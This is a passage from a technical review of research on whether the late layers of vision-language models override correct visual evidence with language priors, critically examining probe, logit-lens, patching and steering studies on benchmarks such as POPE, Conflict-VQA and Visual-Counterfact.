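Before that layer, the gap is close to zero. The researchers found such a layer in all ten main models and on all six datasets. It was layer 9 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, layer 18 of 28 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and slightly under 60% of the way through the three Gemma 3 models (4 to 27 billion parameters). In every model with a published value, it came before the last quarter of the layers. The image can therefore usually influence the answer before the late layers begin, which is necessary for those layers to override that influence.

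The exact layer is less certain. The researchers chose the integration points by eye, and their automatic rule put the point for Gemma 3 4B at layer 16 instead of 20. Some separation is inevitable because they grouped the questions by whether the final answer changed, and a changed answer requires a changed final vector. How early the separation starts is more informative. In a control without this circularity, they paired text-only questions with random photographs. After the integration point, these photographs changed the vectors less than the images in ordinary visual benchmarks did. Before that point, they changed the vectors more in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so an early difference between the runs doesn't show that the model is using the image to answer.

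The researchers also averaged the distance over the layers from the integration point to the last. On VLind-Bench, this average had a rank correlation of about 0.72 with whether Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered correctly, compared with 0.15 for the layers before the point. The higher figure probably overstates how well the measure detects good use of the image. The researchers had rewritten the benchmark's counterfactual statements as questions whose correct answer is always "yes", such as whether the Statue of Liberty is holding a sword. A model that would answer "no" without the image can only be correct if the image changes its answer, so distance and correctness will necessarily be correlated.

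When the researchers compared logit-lens readouts instead of the raw vectors, the correlation on VLind-Bench became slightly negative. The raw vectors are better for finding where two runs separate. But they show only that the image changed something, and a model that mistakes the blue strawberry for a plum would also show a clear integration point.

### Asking about the picture first, then changing only the words

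Fang and colleagues tested the model's perception by asking it questions about the image. For the photograph in which women play soccer and men play volleyball, they asked whether soccer was being played, whether the women were playing soccer and whether the men were playing volleyball. They then asked about false pairings, such as whether the women were playing volleyball. They waited until after these questions to consider how the model filled the blank in the sentence about the women.

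They compared cases where the model kept its wrong text-only answer after seeing the image with cases where the image corrected it. In the uncorrected cases, four models identified the right activity 64 to 93% of the time but rejected the false pairings only 16 to 30% of the time. In the corrected cases, the models rejected the false pairings 53 to 61% of the time. So in many cases where language seemed to override the image, the model was also wrong about who was doing what. A general tendency to answer "yes" could explain part of this, because the right answer was "yes" for all the earlier questions and "no" for the false pairings.

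When a model answered every question about the picture correctly, it also filled the blank correctly 90 to 98% of the time. Accuracy was 2 to 8 percentage points lower when the language prior was very strong. So in this task, models rarely overrode evidence they had perceived correctly, as far as the questions could establish what they had perceived.

To see whether the prior contributed to the remaining errors, Fang and colleagues kept the image fixed and reworded the sentence. Given "A girl is smelling a mushroom that a woman is holding up to her __", Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrongly answered "nose". Replacing "up to her" with "in front of her" lowered the strength of the prior for "nose" from 0.998 to 0.148, and the model correctly answered "face". The rewording didn't change the visual details mentioned in the sentence or the model's answers to questions about the picture.

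The researchers built 500 such pairs across five models, keeping only rewordings that weakened the prior. The pairs show that wording can decide the answer when the model can report the relevant evidence, but not how often this happens. Rewording also changes the grammar around the blank, so the prior may not be the only cause. The method needs no access to internal vectors, so it can be used on closed models but can't show which layers are responsible.

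### When the image itself leads to the wrong answer

A hallucination can also come from the wrong part of the image. In *Contrast Where It Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on the POPE questions about absent objects that often appear alongside the objects in the image. The model wrongly answered "yes" to 453 of the 1,500 questions. For each error, they found the object that received the most attention relative to its size in the middle layers, covered it, and ran the question again. As a control, they covered an area of the same size that contained no labelled object.

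Among the 136 errors that met the matching criteria, covering the suspicious object corrected 23.5% of the answers, compared with 2.2% for covering the control area. In matched cases where the model had correctly answered "no", covering such an object barely changed its preference between "yes" and "no". These hallucinations depended on something in the image, so a language prior alone can't explain them.

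The two causes can work together. A model shown a plate may report a fork because plates and forks often appear together in its training data. The error may disappear when the image is removed, which makes it look purely visual even though a learned association produced it. Increasing attention to the whole image could make the error worse by strengthening the influence of the plate.

Li and colleagues also compared correct and incorrect answers about objects that were present. In layers 10 to 20 of 32, the model put about 1.7 times as much attention on the object when it answered correctly as when it answered incorrectly. In later layers, the ratio fell to about 1.25. Attention may already have carried the evidence to the answer position by then, so the decline alone doesn't show that late layers discard it.

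Newer models still make many errors on visual questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less on these questions than on text and symbolic tasks.

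That figure classifies errors by the kind of question, so it doesn't show what happened inside the model. A model that miscounts the mugs may never have encoded the steam, or may have encoded it and failed to use it. The weak effect of extra reasoning fits both explanations, since reasoning can't recover evidence the model never encoded and may also fail to retrieve evidence it did encode. The result is therefore compatible with the high share of unused evidence in LLaVA and Qwen, which was measured on older models with simpler questions. Before attributing the newer models' errors to their late layers, researchers would need a probe that can detect the evidence needed for counting or reading.

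## Evidence that late layers overturn a correct visual answer

Most of the evidence that late layers overturn correct visual answers comes from the logit lens. Researchers start with a wrong answer and find that the correct one had a higher probability in a middle layer but a lower one by the final layer. They have seen this in captions, in questions with misleading text and in an optical illusion. Judging whether the late layers are untrustworthy also requires knowing what they do when the model answers correctly, which fewer studies have examined.

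### Captions that name absent objects

For images, the claim started with DeCo, a method for reducing hallucinations that Wang and colleagues introduced in October 2024. DeCo adds scores from an earlier layer to the final scores. Two experiments on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 32 layers, motivated this approach.

One experiment tested whether LLaVA's internal vectors can be used to detect that an object is absent from an image. The researchers gave LLaVA a photograph followed by "The image contains" and an object's name, and trained a probe at each layer to predict whether the object was there. They then tested the probes on objects LLaVA had named in its own captions. The best probe was right about 80% of the time on objects LLaVA had wrongly named, and probes at earlier layers did better than those at the last layers.

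The probe's task was easier than the model's, though. The probe read the vector after the object's name, when the model could already compare the word "fork" with the picture, but while writing the caption, the model had to choose the word before it could make that comparison. So LLaVA's vectors contained evidence against the fork, but this doesn't show that a middle layer ranked the right word above "fork".

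In the other experiment, Wang and colleagues collected captions for 500 photographs, cut each one off just before a hallucinated object, and read the probabilities of the next word at every layer. They kept the cases where a correct word was among the most likely final candidates that together held 90% of the probability. When a correct word's probability exceeded the hallucinated word's by a set margin, it did so mainly in layers 20 to 28. In their example, the probabilities of the correct words "umbrella" and "blue" then fell sharply from about layer 30, while those of the hallucinated words "bird" and "green" rose.

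Layers 20 to 28 weren't reliable either. The candidate with the highest probability anywhere in that range was a correct word 61.69% of the time. Widening the range to layers 15 to 28 raised this to 71.14%.

To find out where the hallucinated words came from, Wang and colleagues removed the image and kept the text. The hallucinated word was still among the candidates in 91.05% of cases. This fits a language prior, but many objects are plausible after "Additionally, there is a", so a word can easily remain a candidate. Wang and colleagues give no matching figure for correct words. If correct words such as "umbrella" remain candidates about as often, the 91% figure doesn't distinguish hallucinations from correct words. LLaVA had also generated the preceding text with the image as input, so the run without the image still had some information about the scene.

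Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding How Knowledge Evolves in Large Vision-Language Models*, found a related pattern in LLaVA-1.5. The probability of most words stays near zero until about layer 20 and then rises steeply. For some words, it jumps again close to the output. In the hallucinations they show, this is where the wrong word overtakes the right one, such as "dog" overtaking "sheep" or "red" overtaking "black".

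But the second jump also occurs in accurate captions. For words such as "boy" and "standing", the word the model eventually wrote took the lead only after the late jump. Punctuation and other easy words showed no late jump. A late jump therefore seems to mark a word with several serious candidates, and it can lead to the right or wrong choice. The study shows examples of both outcomes but doesn't report how often each occurs. In most of the examples in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the true count briefly leads at a middle layer before the late layers favour the usual count, but these examples don't show how often this happens in general either.

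### Passages that contradict the photograph

Li and colleagues, who built Conflict-VQA, give the most detailed diagnosis. In one of their examples, a photograph shows a yellow banana next to brown donuts, and a passage says the banana appears brown. The truthful and false passages for each question differ in only one statement, so a change in the answer must come from that statement.

The researchers wanted to study how models resolve conflicts, not failures of perception, so for each model they kept only the questions it answered correctly in all five trials with the truthful passage. This left 1,212 of the 5,969 questions for LLaVA-1.5, 2,506 for LLaVA-1.6 and 5,252 for Qwen3-VL.

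A model can pass this filter without using the image, because the truthful passage states the answer (for example, that the banana is yellow). A stricter filter would give the model the question and the image without the passage.

They tracked the conflict through the layers with the log ratio from the section on readouts, here between the answer that the image supports and the one in the false passage. They call it the Modal Dominance Ratio (MDR), which is positive when a layer favours the image's answer. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, the average MDR stayed positive at every layer for questions the model answered correctly. For questions where it followed the false passage, the average was positive in the early and middle layers and turned negative in the late ones. In the banana example, "yellow" was the top word by layers 19 to 21 of 32. After layer 21, "brown" took first place and "yellow" fell to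 about tenth.

They also located the main change in each question. They first found the layer with the largest drop in entropy, which is where the model's probabilities narrow most abruptly to a few words. From there on, they looked for the largest Jensen–Shannon divergence between the word probabilities of neighbouring layers, and called that point the transition layer. Subtracting the average MDR before the transition from the average after it gives the direction of the shift:

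$$\Delta \mathrm{MDR} = \overline{\mathrm{MDR}}_{\text{after}} - \overline{\mathrm{MDR}}_{\text{before}}$$

The shift was towards the text in 85% of the failures and towards the image in 89% of the successes under conflict. Large transitions occurred at similar depths in right and wrong answers, so their presence or depth alone isn't enough to identify an override.

The 85% includes failures in which the late layers didn't overturn a visual answer. A shift from +2 to −3 is a reversal, but a shift from −0.5 to −3 also counts, even though the text was ahead all along. The way the researchers sorted the questions also makes a high figure likely. Every failure ends with a negative MDR, so any failure that starts near zero has to move towards the text. The same reasoning applies in reverse to the 89%.

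The average curve is better evidence of an override because it changes sign. Oddly, though, the image's answer was already ahead in the early layers, where the last position usually contains little about the image. Part of that lead may come from the readout, since Li and colleagues used only the logit lens and their formula leaves out the final normalisation. Part may come from the questions. For questions about whether an object is present, the instructions for generating the passages always made "no" the correct answer and "yes" the false one. A model that drifts towards "yes" in its last layers for any reason would therefore appear to be drifting towards the text.

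None of this explains away the banana example, where "yellow" ranked first in the whole vocabulary before "brown" displaced it. That is much stronger evidence than a small lead over one rival, but there is no count of how many failures follow the same pattern.

### A line and eleven dots

*Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues, 2026) used a picture with a short slanted line on the left and a column of 11 dots on the right. If extended, the line would reach the top dot. The 131 human participants chose position 4.65 from the top on average, and only six chose the top dot. Five vision-language models, including GPT-5.5 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the top dot in 2 of 299 trials.

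Qwen2.5-VL-32B's image encoder encoded the line well. Probes trained on 68 similar pictures predicted which dot the line pointed to with an average error of 0.61 dots. The model's own answers, which numbered the dots from the top, were off by an average of 4.22 dots.

The researchers then supplied the opening words of the answer and read the probabilities of the digits at all 64 layers. After "The line would hit the", the correct "1" was the most probable digit in layers 35 to 45, where its probability peaked at 0.4 to 0.5. Its probability then fell between about layers 45 and 63, ending at 0.04, while "5" ended at 0.29. After "The topmost dot is the", "1" was also the most probable digit in the middle layers, but it ended at 0.94.

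This comparison shows that the late layers don't suppress "1" in every context. It's less clear that the middle layers had identified where the line goes, because the correct answer was always "1", which is also the first digit of "10" and "11". The curve would look the same if the middle layers favoured "1" whenever the model was about to number a dot. After "The number five is the", "5" led instead, but that opening names the digit. The ten runs for each opening add little evidence, since the picture and the words were identical every time.

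Watanabe and colleagues recommend repeating the test with a correct dot in the middle of the column. If the line pointed to dot 7 and "7" led in layers 35 to 45, a general preference for "1" could no longer explain the result.

The bias also differs from the prior that strawberries are red. None of the four models tested could name the illusion, so they are unlikely to have memorised its wrong answer. The researchers suggest that the models learned from human descriptions how people tend to misjudge lines. Telling Qwen to ignore prior knowledge and use only the line's geometry barely helped, moving its average answer from 5.45 to 5.20.

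### Sound against picture, and long options against short ones

A similar conflict arises in models that take both video and sound. In *Compositional Failure in Audio-Visual LLMs*, Sudheer, Li and colleagues (2026) tested VideoLLaMA 2 on clips whose soundtrack didn't match the picture, such as a dog with the noise of a car. The model's top word stopped changing at about layer 25.5 of 28. Switching off any one of 21 attention heads in layers 15 to 18 increased the error rate. The researchers infer that the model detects the mismatch in those layers and that later layers override this detection.

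However, an answer that settles late has not necessarily replaced a correct one. In these clips, the logit lens showed no substantial probability for the target word before layer 18. The evidence for the 21 heads is also weak. The test used 100 clips and a threshold of one percentage point, so a single clip was enough to meet it. Sudheer and colleagues call the link between the heads and the late commitment correlational.

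In *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-Omni's captions scored 23% for describing the sound on videos with swapped soundtracks, compared with 60% on ordinary videos. Words decoded from the model's audio positions scored 61.4%, so those positions held much of the information missing from the captions. Blocking the caption's words from attending to the video in the deeper layers made the captions describe the sound better. Here visual information overrode sound, which is a different conflict from text overriding an image.

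Some errors form much earlier. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) covers 73 clips that an audio model answered correctly from the sound but wrongly from a written caption. In 58.9% of them, the wrong concept had taken over within the first fifth of the layers.

A change described as a "late-layer override" can also start halfway through the model. In *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B questions about birds in which the correct option was short and the wrong ones were long. Its accuracy was 38 percentage points lower than with options of equal length. They attribute the drop to late layers suppressing visual evidence. But across 200 questions, the longest wrong option moved ahead of the correct one on average at layer 14 of 28 and stayed ahead. Before that, the two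 were almost level, so on average the model had no clear preference for the correct option that later layers could overturn.

### Counting repairs as well as overrides

A study that starts from wrong final answers can find overrides, where a middle layer was right and the last layer is wrong. It can't find repairs, where a middle layer was wrong and the last layer is right, because every repair ends in a correct answer. Suppose a researcher reads a middle layer and the last layer on 1,000 questions, with these invented results:

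| | Last layer right | Last layer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer right | 500 | 60 | 560 |
| Middle layer wrong | 240 | 200 | 440 |
| Total | 740 | 260 | 1,000 |

Someone who examines only the 260 wrong answers will find that the middle layer had the right one in 60 of them, or 23%. Those 60 overrides are real. But the late layers also repaired 240 answers, so taking every answer from the middle layer would lower accuracy from 74% to 56%. With $r$ repairs and $b$ overrides among $N$ questions, the difference in accuracy is

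$$A_{\text{last}} - A_{\text{middle}} = \frac{r - b}{N}$$

Similarly, a correction applied only to suspected overrides improves accuracy in this example only if $60h > 240f$, where $h$ is the share of overrides it corrects and $f$ is the share of repairs it mistakenly undoes. So $h$ has to be more than four times $f$. A rule that corrects half the overrides lowers accuracy if it also undoes more than one in eight repairs. Even a perfect rule would raise accuracy only to 80%.

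Starting from errors is a sensible way to study how late layers override a correct answer, but it doesn't measure how often they do so compared with how often they repair a wrong one. The layer trace in the DeCo study has this limit because it started only from hallucinated objects, although the study's probes also covered objects that LLaVA had named correctly. The illusion study used a single picture that Qwen2.5-VL-32B always got wrong when counting from the top. Wang, Zhang and colleagues did look at accurate captions, and Li and colleagues measured the direction of the shift in successes as well as failures.

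The Conflict-VQA percentages can be used to estimate roughly how many questions shift towards the image and how many towards the text. With the false passage, LLaVA-1.6 answered 42% of questions correctly. If 89% of its correct answers and 15% of its incorrect ones shifted towards the image, then about 46 of every 100 questions shifted towards the image and 54 towards the text. Qwen3-VL answered 76% correctly, so with the same shares, about 71 would shift towards the image and 29 towards the text. These are only illustrations, because the shares come from LLaVA-1.6 on its filtered questions and a shift isn't necessarily a change of answer. But the same shares could support correcting one model and not another, depending on how often each answers correctly. Every question in this test also came with a false passage, unlike most real prompts.

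Text-only models provide some evidence that later layers correct mistakes. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. It reports how often a wrong prediction became correct from one layer to the next, and how often a correct one became wrong. In the later layers, corrections were more common.

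*Wrong Before Right* (2026) tested whether late layers repair earlier mistakes by scaling down what the last 15% of layers add to the residual stream. If they do, weakening them should do the most damage on questions where support for the right answer had dipped in the middle layers. Qwen-7B showed this pattern under one way of scoring the answers, and results from Llama-8B partly supported it.

Whether late layers help or hurt can depend on the prompt. *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) tested text-only models with a set of worked examples before each question. Accuracy tended to rise with depth when the examples were correct, but earlier layers were more accurate than the last one when the examples were wrong. Testing only misleading prompts would therefore make the late layers seem harmful in general.

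### When a middle layer is right by default

A middle layer can also give the right answer without having used the image. *Encoded but Disconnected* (Zhang, 2026) examined three models' errors on POPE's yes/no questions. It counted an error as having a correct middle-layer answer if that answer was the top word in at least one layer of a chosen window, which spanned 12 to 21 layers depending on the model. This was true of 74.5% of errors for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 91.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 68.5% for InternVL3-8B. Later layers appear to override a correct answer in most of these errors, but the count doesn't test whether that answer came from the image.

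When a model wrongly answered "no", the middle layers had favoured "yes" in 95 to 100% of cases, but when it wrongly answered "yes", they had favoured "no" in fewer than 5%. The middle layers leaned towards "yes" almost regardless of what was in the photograph, which happened to be correct whenever the object was present. The high counts could therefore reflect a default answer rather than a visual judgement that the late layers overturned.

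Zhang also tried activation patching, copying middle-layer vectors from questions the model had answered correctly into runs where it had failed. At most 1 in 50 answers became correct, whichever layer and position he patched. He concludes that the correct answer in the middle layers has no causal effect on the output.

That conclusion is hard to draw from this design because Zhang required the two questions to have opposite correct answers. So if the model had wrongly answered "no", the copied vector came from a question where "no" was correct. There is no reason to expect such a vector to change the answer to "yes", even if that layer fully controls the output. A more informative test would compare the effect of copying a vector from a photograph that contains the object with that of copying one from an otherwise similar photograph that doesn't.

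### Is the imbalance between text and images to blame?

The usual explanation for late-layer override is that the language model was trained on far more text than image–text pairs. Li and colleagues add that visual training typically updates the projector and the language model but not the image encoder, and they suggest that the deeper layers therefore keep strong priors from text. Wang, Zhang and colleagues propose one possible reason: once the model has extracted the information in the image, the remaining layers add prior knowledge, such as the fact that apples are red.

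None of these studies varied the amount of text or image data, so the explanation is still a hypothesis. It also doesn't account for why the late layers in particular would be affected, since the middle layers went through the same text training and the visual training usually updates the late layers as well.

*Overthinking the Truth* reports a similar pattern in text-only models, which further complicates the evidence. Wang, Zhang and colleagues say that the late jumps they found are specific to vision-language models, but the comparison they describe uses a single text-only question. The audio-visual results suggest a broader version of the hypothesis. Selvakumar and colleagues found that their audio-visual model's descriptions of sound closely resembled those of the vision-language model it was built from, so its late layers may favour whichever input earlier training relied on most.

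The Conflict-VQA results may have a simpler explanation. People usually give a model accurate background information, so training may teach it to trust a passage in the prompt. Such a model would call the banana brown even if it had seen as many images as texts. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on different proportions of text and images, then count overrides and repairs in each, with and without a misleading passage. Li and colleagues leave the role of training data and model size to such experiments.

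## Evidence that the visual answer wins only late

Recoloured photographs produce a different pattern from the false passages in Conflict-VQA. When shown a blue banana, most models answer "blue". Several studies find that the expected colour leads in the earlier layers, where reading off the answer would give "yellow", and that the image's colour overtakes it later, at a depth that varies widely between models.

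### Ten models and a blue banana

The largest study of this kind is the one by Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, which covers ten models of up to 72 billion parameters. They used 493 recoloured objects and 727 reversed size relations from Visual-Counterfact. At the last position of the prompt, they applied the logit lens at every layer and compared the logit of the image's answer, $v$, with that of the expected answer, $p$. Leaving out some minor conditions, the crossover is the first layer where the image's answer leads and keeps its lead at the next layer:

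$$l_{\text{cross}} = \min\{\, l : v^{(l)} > p^{(l)} \text{ and } v^{(l+1)} > p^{(l+1)} \,\}$$

For colour, they found:

| Model | Layers | Average crossover | Depth | Image's colour ahead at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-7B | 30 | 10.8 | 36% | 91% |
| LLaVA-Next | 32 | 12.7 | 40% | 82% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | 13.5 | 42% | 91% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 40 | 20.6 | 52% | 91% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 28 | 16.8 | 60% | 96% |
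| BLIP-2 | 32 | 19.9 | 62% | 92% |
| InternVL2-8B | 32 | 21.2 | 66% | 58% |
| InternVL2-26B | 48 | 17.7 | 37% | 87% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 28 | 19.8 | 71% | 75% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 80 | 45.6 | 57% | 96% |

The expected colour leads at first, and the image's colour usually overtakes it before the final few layers. In every model, the average crossover comes before the last quarter of the layers. The larger versions of InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL cross over earlier than the smaller ones and favour the image more often. But the larger LLaVA-1.5 crosses over later than the smaller one and favours the image no more often.

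For size, the crossovers occur between 45% and 70% of depth, and the image's answer leads at the end in 58% to 92% of cases. These figures are less reliable because asking "Which is smaller?" instead of "Which is bigger?" lowered agreement to 48–54%. The models may have been reacting to the word "bigger" without comparing the objects.

The colour figures have a problem too, because many of the apparent failures were probably not wrong answers. In a later experiment on 293 of the recoloured objects, InternVL2-8B answered with the image's colour 83.6% of the time, although that colour led at the last layer in only 58% of cases. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the figures were 88.4% and 75%. The gap is probably because a model often starts its answer with another word, such as "The", before it names the colour.

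InternVL2-26B's sensitivity to wording fits this explanation. The image's colour led in only 55 to 57% of cases when the question began with "Can you tell me" or "Describe", which invite a full sentence. It led in more than 76% with the other phrasings. Part of the rise from 58% to 87% between the two InternVL2 models could therefore reflect how they begin their answers.

The crossover also doesn't show whether "blue" later loses the lead. If "blue" takes the lead at layer 15 and loses it at layer 28, the example has a crossover at layer 15 but counts as a failure at the end. The summary figures don't separate such cases from those where "blue" never led.

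### Did the failures encode the colour less well?

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues ran each model on the recoloured photograph and on the ordinary one, and measured the distance between the two sets of vectors three quarters of the way to the crossover. Across the ten models, the average distance in successes was between 0.81 and 1.20 times the average in failures. The difference wasn't statistically significant in six models. Of the other four, three had a significantly larger distance in failures, and only LLaVA-1.5-7B had a significantly smaller one. Together with the probes described earlier, this is good evidence that most failures arise after the model has encoded the colour.

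They also report that encoding strength doesn't predict which models succeed (a rank correlation of 0.20 across seven models), while the gap between the two logits at the last layer does (0.85). Neither correlation is very informative. A success means the image's colour has the higher logit at the last layer, so a model with a larger average gap will almost always have more successes. The encoding measure compares raw distances between models whose vectors differ greatly in length (the average is 3.8 in LLaVA-Next and 179 in Janus-Pro).

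The distance between the runs kept growing up to the last layer in all ten models, and the researchers conclude that the network never suppresses the visual information. This distance can grow even if the vectors' directions become more alike, because vectors usually get longer with depth. *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* compares runs with and without an image using cosine distance, which ignores length. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the cosine distance peaks in the middle-to-late layers and then declines.

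### What the patching and steering experiments establish

For activation patching, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues took 100 colour examples in each of nine models. They ran the model on a yellow banana, stored its vectors at a layer shortly before the crossover (layer 12 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 18 of 28 in Qwen2-VL-7B), and inserted them into the run with the blue banana. The effect depended on which positions they replaced:

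| Positions replaced | Answers that changed from the image's colour to the expected one |
|---|---|
| All | 60–84% |
| Image positions only | 51–84% |
| Text positions only | 0–2% |
| Last position only | 0–1% |

They take the first row as proof that this layer causally controls the answer, but replacing every vector at any layer would give the same result. The later layers then receive exactly what they would have received for the yellow banana, so the model answers as if it had seen one. The result also doesn't show a language prior winning, because "yellow" is the correct answer for the inserted vectors. Nor is it surprising that none of the 900 patches changed an answer from the expected colour to the image's colour, because the inserted vectors came from a photograph without the unusual colour.

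The other rows show that the colour that decides the answer is still at the image positions at that depth. Replacing the last position has almost no effect, because attention in later layers can bring in "blue" again from the image. The layers after the patch are therefore needed for the image's colour to win. A model that stopped at that depth would not yet have moved the colour to the position where it answers.

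The researchers also tried to improve the answers by steering, or adding a fixed vector to the model's internal vectors while it runs. They used 200 examples to compute the average difference between the model's internal vectors for recoloured and ordinary photographs, then added a multiple of it at every position. On the other 293 examples, this raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.4 percentage points in the three models tested. A second version used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits a vector into many features that can be adjusted separately. It raised accuracy by 2.0 to 3.8 points, with the largest gain in InternVL2-8B, where it corrected 14 answers and made 3 correct ones wrong.

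Steering worked best in early layers. In InternVL2-8B, both versions gained more than 3 points at layer 3 of 32 but at most 0.3 at layer 26, which suggests that the decision is easier to influence before it begins to form. The gains are small, though, and come from the best of five layers per model. The test also contained only recoloured objects, and a vector that represents "this object has an unusual colour" might make the model name the wrong colour for an ordinary yellow banana.

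### When the late victory of the image is a mistake

Golovanevsky and colleagues had already traced three of these model families with the logit lens, and their results depended heavily on the question. When they asked for the colour of "this" strawberry, the colour in the image was well ahead by the middle layers and rarely lost its lead, although the probability of "red" rose slightly in the mid-to-late layers. When they asked about "most" strawberries, "red", the correct answer from memory, gained probability in the mid-to-late layers, but "blue", the colour in the image, overtook it in the final ones.

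The lead switched between the colour in the image and the expected colour at least once in 58% of LLaVA-Next's colour examples with the "most" question, compared with 25% for Qwen2-VL and 11% for Janus-Pro. In the examples where the lead changed, LLaVA-Next averaged 1.24 changes towards the image and 0.79 towards the expected colour, while Janus-Pro averaged 0.50 and 0.69. So the late layers don't consistently favour language or the image, even on the same photographs.

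### Early layers make more mistakes

The right answer also emerges with depth on yes/no questions about objects. In *Spotlight and Shadow*, Wu, Jin and colleagues (2026) decoded answers from every layer on POPE. The hallucination rate was highest in the shallow layers, at 61% for LLaVA-1.5 and 44% for LLaVA-NeXT. It then fell fairly steadily towards the end of the network in LLaVA-1.5, while in LLaVA-NeXT it fell and then rose again in the deeper layers.

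High error rates in shallow layers are a good reason not to take answers from them, but they don't show that language priors cause the errors. The researchers attribute the errors to language priors because shallow layers can't yet connect the visual vectors to words. The errors could also come from random guessing, which gets about half of POPE's yes-or-no questions wrong, or from the output head, which decodes early vectors badly.

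The same study also found that object recognition peaked at layer 25 in LLaVA-1.5 and layer 17 in LLaVA-NeXT, then fell by 4.45% and 11.12%, respectively, in the deeper layers. In LLaVA-1.5, recognition declined over the same layers in which the hallucination rate generally continued to fall, so each measure, taken alone, would lead to the opposite conclusion about the last layers.

Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, measured how far the correct token leads every other token:

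$$M^{(l)} = z^{(l)}_{\text{correct}} - \max_{y \ne \text{correct}} z^{(l)}_y$$

On POPE's hardest questions, the average margin in LLaVA-1.5-7B stayed near zero for the first 16 layers, began to rise around layer 21 and peaked at 9.2 at layer 31 of 32. In Qwen2-VL-7B, it peaked at 8.4 at layer 27 of 28. In PaliGemma-3B, however, it peaked at layer 14 of 18 and then partly declined. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the same figures for the same three models, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

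The margin can peak late even if some late components are unnecessary. When Mann and colleagues bypassed the whole MLP at layer 25 of 28 in Qwen2-VL, accuracy on 100 questions rose by 5 percentage points. This is a weak test, however, because accuracy was only 55% before the bypass.

The margin predicted correctness with an AUC of only 0.63 to 0.72. At the last layer, it should separate right from wrong answers almost perfectly, because a positive margin there means that the correct token ranks first. Either these figures come from earlier layers, or the researchers often tracked a different token from the one that determined whether the answer counted as correct.

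### A late return to the image?

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Vision Meet Language?*, set the vectors at the image positions to zero, one layer at a time, to see which layers depend on the image. Beyond about layer 20, this usually made little difference. But in LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-Next, InstructBLIP and VIP-LLaVA, accuracy fell again at one deep layer, such as layer 29 of 32. They call this a review layer and suggest that the model uses the image again there before answering. They found no such layer in the Qwen models.

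The drop at layer 29 may not mean that the model uses the image a second time there. In an ordinary forward pass, vectors set to zero at layer 25 can't recover the image by layer 29. If the model depended on the image at layer 29, removing it at layer 25 should therefore hurt at least as much as removing it at layer 29. The drop may instead come from suddenly giving this layer's attention vectors unlike those it normally receives. Layer 29 is still unusual in LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-Next, where its attention differs from that of the neighbouring layers.

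*Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) reports that deeper layers attend more to the image regions that contain the evidence than to other regions, even when the model answers incorrectly.

Song and colleagues also took answers directly from intermediate layers of Qwen2.5-VL. Accuracy was nearly zero before layer 18 and increased at deeper layers. The chain-of-embedding study also found the integration point at layer 18 of 28 in the 7-billion-parameter version. Because one study measured answers and the other compared vectors, their agreement is encouraging support for the view that useful visual answers emerge late.

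### Text-only models guess first as well

Part of this pattern also appears in models that process only text. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied the tuned lens to four text-only models as they continued Wikipedia passages. In Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time at the first layer and about a third of the time at the last. The later layers replaced roughly 80% of these early guesses.

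The tuned lens itself could produce such guesses, because the best prediction from an uninformative vector is a common word. Gupta and colleagues therefore also tested the models with activation patching, which doesn't depend on the lens. They took the vector at the answer position of a question about sentiment and inserted it into a multiple-choice question with options A to D. Pythia still answered with a letter when they patched the early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched the later ones. The early layers had therefore not yet fixed the set of possible answers, and later layers could still determine it.

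In tuned-lens readings, the valid options rose to the top of the ranking in the first half of the network, and the models chose among them in the second half. In the sentiment task, "positive" stayed ahead on average until the last layer, regardless of the text. An answer that leads in the middle layers can therefore be a default that does not yet reflect the evidence. Such a default could also explain why the middle layers in Zhang's POPE study favoured "yes" almost regardless of the photograph.

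### Language-dominated layers can still carry visual evidence

Several papers find language-like vectors in the late layers and infer that the model has stopped using the image. Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026) write in *How Vision Becomes Language* that the model may instead have moved the visual evidence into the vectors for the question's words. For example, once attention has copied "blue" from the image to the word "strawberry", a measurement that treats all question positions as language will count the strawberry's colour as linguistic information.

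They averaged the vectors at the image positions into one vector, $X_V$, and those at the question positions into another, $X_L$. They then estimated how much each reveals about the answer $Y$, using mutual information $I$, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Partial information decomposition splits the total into four parts:

$$I(X_V, X_L; Y) = R + U_V + U_L + S$$

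Here $R$ is information that both vectors contain, $U_V$ is unique to the image positions, $U_L$ is unique to the question positions, and $S$ is available only from the two together. On six types of question about everyday photographs, $U_L$ made up about 82% of the total and $U_V$ about 6% at the last layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B. The share of $U_L$ rose sharply from about layer 19 of 32. LLaVA-1.6-7B gave almost the same results.

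The researchers kept only questions that the models answered correctly, so a model can answer correctly even when "language" in this sense dominates its last layer. The 82% therefore can't be read as the share of answers that come from a language prior.

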